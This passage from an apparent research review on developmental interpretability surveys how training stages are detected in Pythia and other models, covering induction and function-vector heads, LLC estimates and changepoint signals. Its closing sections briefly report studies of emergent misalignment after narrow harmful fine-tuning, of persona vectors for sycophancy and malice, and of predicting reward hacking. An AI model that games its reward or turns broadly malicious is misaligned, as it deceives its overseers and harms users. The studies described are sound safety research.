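In seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. Many had been strong induction heads earlier, but the researchers found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads.

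The function-vector heads were also much more important than induction heads for few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task the model has to learn from a few examples in its prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads reduced this accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens.

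This is a serious problem for using bursts to decide what to study. The burst near step 1,000 would lead an interpreter to induction heads, but the mechanism that eventually does most of the few-shot learning grows gradually over more than 120,000 steps. The burst did identify some of the heads that later contribute to few-shot learning, but many of them stopped functioning as induction heads along the way. An interpreter would have noticed this change only by continuing to measure those heads with a score for the new function.

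It is still unclear whether the models needed the induction heads first. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help a model learn the later mechanism. The heads may instead do several jobs throughout training, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads over more kinds of information. Removing induction heads during training would help to distinguish these explanations. With only eight checkpoints per model, the data show the order of the changes but not how abruptly each head changed.

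### LLC estimates for billions of weights

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They used only selected checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, so their estimates follow training coarsely. They wanted to know whether the LLC predicts how far a model can be compressed, and did not divide training into stages.

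The estimated LLC rose smoothly in the models with more than 70 million weights, but this is weak evidence that large models have no distinct stages. The measurements began after induction heads had formed, and a short plateau could easily have fallen between two checkpoints. They also stopped two-thirds of the way through training because Pythia's original runs appeared to have become unstable.

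The main result concerns the accuracy of the estimates. Since the true values are unknown, Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check. They rounded the weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. In theory, the number of bits needed for each weight should be about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the LLC, d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted increase in loss. A higher LLC therefore calls for finer rounding.

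For much of training, the estimated LLC and the number of values needed had a nearly linear relationship, with an R² of at least 0.98 after the researchers excluded some checkpoints. This is encouraging, but two quantities that both rise during training will usually be correlated. Plotting the number of values against the training step produced similar curves. A more demanding test for stage detection would be to check whether the two quantities pause at the same time.

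### How much sampling a large model needs

An LLC curve for a whole model of this size takes much less compute than training the model. For the largest model, Urdshals and colleagues ran four sampling chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. Each estimate used about 26 million tokens and took around 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. A hundred checkpoints would take 350 GPU-hours and 2.6 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what Pythia trained on. Training the model would take roughly 8,600 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

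Shorter texts would reduce the computation further. Four chains of 200 steps, with batches of 64 sequences of 55 tokens, would use 2.8 million tokens per checkpoint. A hundred checkpoints would need 0.28 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens used to train Pythia. But 55 tokens are too few to show how a model uses long contexts.

For the small language model in the original stage study, computing the LLC curve took over 30 times as much computation as training. The ratio is much lower for Pythia, mainly because larger models train on far more text, while the sampling chains did not get longer. The main uncertainty about these estimates is whether such short chains are adequate. Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps per estimate for their largest test networks, which were much smaller than Pythia-6.9B.

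The sampler settings give some reason for concern. In a direction where the loss is flat, a chain of plain SGLD starts at the checkpoint and gradually spreads out until the spring stops it. After t steps, the variance has reached this fraction of its final value:

1 − exp(−ηγt)

Here η is the step size and γ is the stiffness of the spring. Urdshals and colleagues set γ to 300 for all models but used a much smaller η for the larger ones. For the model with 14 million weights, η was 0.001 and each chain had 200 steps, so the fraction is almost exactly 1. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, η was 0.000003 and each chain had 100 steps, so the fraction is about 0.09.

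The adaptive sampler may have spread out much faster than this calculation suggests. If it didn't, the estimates for large models will be too low, especially where many directions are only slightly curved. Running a few chains ten times longer at several checkpoints would be a good test. Stage detection would still work if the values changed, as long as the shape of the curve stayed the same.

Another concern is that Urdshals and colleagues did not use the temperature that Watanabe's theorem supports, because it made sampling unstable. They say the main limitations of their work are sensitivity to such settings and a likely gap between estimated and true LLCs.

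Finding which components changed is the larger practical obstacle. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 attention heads. If estimating a refined LLC for one head took as long as estimating the LLC for the whole model, measuring every head at one checkpoint would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Measuring three checkpoints would take more computation than training the model. A researcher could instead measure a sample of heads, but would then need another way to choose them.

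### From a date to a mechanism

Other detectors are easier to run on large models, but so far they have shown when stages occur without identifying the mechanisms behind them. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) used a changepoint test on Pythia-410M. This kind of test divides a series of measurements into segments so that the values within each segment are as similar as possible. It adds a penalty for each boundary to avoid splitting the series at every small fluctuation. Like the threshold in the plateau rule, the size of this penalty affects how many stages a researcher finds.

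The measurement describes how abruptly linguistic information becomes available from one layer to the next. At each layer, Rahbar trained simple classifiers to recover properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy across layers. The curves' average steepness rose from 40 to 66 at a boundary the test placed at step 256.

Rahbar had predicted that the steepness would jump when induction heads formed, and interprets the earlier timing as a separate change in the model's representations. The checkpoints are too far apart to be sure, because Pythia's next public one is at step 512 and the law that Aoyama and colleagues derived puts the onset of induction heads between those two checkpoints. Even if the changes are separate, the index combines information from all layers, so it doesn't identify a particular head or MLP to examine.

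A signal that Xu measured is more specific because it applies to individual heads. It counts how many directions a head's outputs effectively use across many sequences:

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σσ_j²

The σ_i are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, which measure how far the outputs spread in each direction. If the outputs spread equally over k directions, the number is k. For the strongest final induction head in Pythia-1B, this number rose from 2.6 at step 64 to 27 at step 256, before the head's attention showed the induction pattern.

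Xu estimates that the signal came 12 times earlier than the induction pattern, measured in training tokens. That figure depends on the choice of checkpoints, since the main comparison skipped from step 512 to step 3,000. A separate check at step 1,000 found a head with 125 times the typical attention to the correct token, far above the threshold. If this was the same head, the signal came at most four times earlier.

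A rise at about step 256 in two Pythia models, on two different measures, would be a reasonable place to start looking for an unknown early change, but no one has yet found one using either measure. Xu's signal also depends on sequences designed to test induction, and the heads with the highest values over training were often attention sinks or general-purpose heads in the first two layers. Finding the induction heads among them still required an induction score.

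Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, propose a still broader signal. At each layer, they measure how distinct a document's representations are from those of other documents, and how many directions those representations vary in. In untrained networks, these quantities drift towards extremes from layer to layer, while in trained models they settle in a narrow region. They call the change between these patterns in Pythia-1.4B a phase transition, defined by where the representations settle, not by a jump in a training curve or a shift of the Bayesian posterior. The signal distinguishes trained from untrained networks, which is much too coarse to guide a search for circuits.

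Tracking features across checkpoints is more promising for this purpose. Each feature that a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder finds comes with examples of text that activate it, so an interpreter who sees a feature appear during training knows when it appeared and has text to study. Barez and colleagues summarise several such studies, including work by Ge and colleagues (2026). In these studies, features for individual tokens and surface patterns form before more abstract ones.

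Feature directions also keep drifting after their meaning is established, so comparing two checkpoints can make an old feature that has rotated look new. These studies follow features directly and don't need stage boundaries, so their success would not show that stage detection works.

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have demonstrated refined LLCs only on toy models, and that nearly all evidence for the LLC as a detector comes from matching changes in a completed curve to events researchers already knew about. The studies of circuits in larger models also relied on prior knowledge, since they tracked induction heads, name-mover heads and function-vector heads using scores designed for mechanisms that others had already described.

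### Whether stages blur together as models grow

A larger model may learn so many things at once that no boundaries between stages are visible. Suppose each new mechanism takes a tenth of training to form, on the detector's time scale, and that mechanisms start forming at random times. With five mechanisms, nothing is forming for about 59 per cent of training, so a curve that sums their effects will have clear plateaus. With 500 equally important mechanisms, about 50 are forming at any moment. The slope of the curve then varies by only about 13 per cent, so there are no plateaus to detect. This matches the smooth LLC curves for the larger Pythia models, although widely spaced checkpoints could also produce them.

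However, many mechanisms depend on the same earlier structures, which could cause them to form together. Olsson and colleagues still saw a bump in the loss of their largest models when induction heads appeared. In Pythia, several other kinds of head emerged within a few billion tokens of the induction heads. A cluster like this keeps the boundary visible, but the boundary then marks many changes at once, which an interpreter still has to separate.

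Large changes can also happen well after this early period. In OLMo 1B, Xu found that the share of heads acting as attention sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu describes this as a sharp phase transition, but the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training, so the change may have been gradual. In Pythia-1B and OLMoE, the share rose more steadily.

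The natural response to blurring is to measure smaller parts of the model or narrower kinds of data. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues (2024) that tracked the loss on each of a million tokens through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at points consistent between runs. So there are probably abrupt changes beneath smooth overall curves in models larger than the toy transformers. But an interpreter then also has to search a million curves, and grouping them well becomes as important as detecting the changes.

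### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. It suits developmental methods because runs are short and researchers can often save a checkpoint at every step. They also have the starting model, so they can look for what changed instead of explaining the whole model.

Researchers have reported phase transitions, meaning fast changes in measured curves, in emergent misalignment, which is relevant to safety. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a rank-1 adapter, an update to one weight matrix defined by two vectors, and found that a transition in the adapter corresponded to one in the model's behaviour. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed later than one would expect from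 the peak in gradient size.

As in pretraining, an interpreter who examined only the checkpoints around the change in behaviour could therefore miss when its cause began to form. However, the adapter experiment made it unusually easy to find where the change occurred, because the researchers had restricted the update to one matrix. The experiment does not show that an interpreter could use a transition to find the right components after ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter every layer.

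Signals that locate a change inside the model usually require knowing what to look for. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality. As with the prefix-matching score, researchers must first define what to measure, so persona vectors are better for monitoring a known risk than for discovering an unknown mechanism.

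Developmental stages may be harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs. The free energy argument assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution, but in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, which change as it learns. Researchers could still estimate an LLC on a fixed set of text at each checkpoint. A plateau would then show that the loss around the weights had stopped changing on that text, but the reward may affect behaviour that this loss doesn't measure.

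More direct signals may be enough to choose checkpoints. Barez and colleagues report that Abahana and colleagues (2026) classified changes between successive checkpoints of a model trained on human feedback. One category was reward hacking, in which the reward rises while people would judge the outputs to be worse. A statistical model predicted reward hacking before it occurred, using measurements such as the diversity of outputs and the uncertainty of the reward model. It scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, these measurements do not identify the mechanism behind the behaviour.

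Outside researchers can run such tests on open models by saving their own checkpoints during fine-tuning. Repeating a large pretraining run is far too expensive for most of them, so they depend on released checkpoints from models such as Pythia, which has up to 12 billion weights, and Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion. The companies that train frontier models rarely share their checkpoints. Only they could save extra checkpoints during those runs when a signal changes, then test whether researchers find a mechanism faster by studying those checkpoints than by studying the final model.
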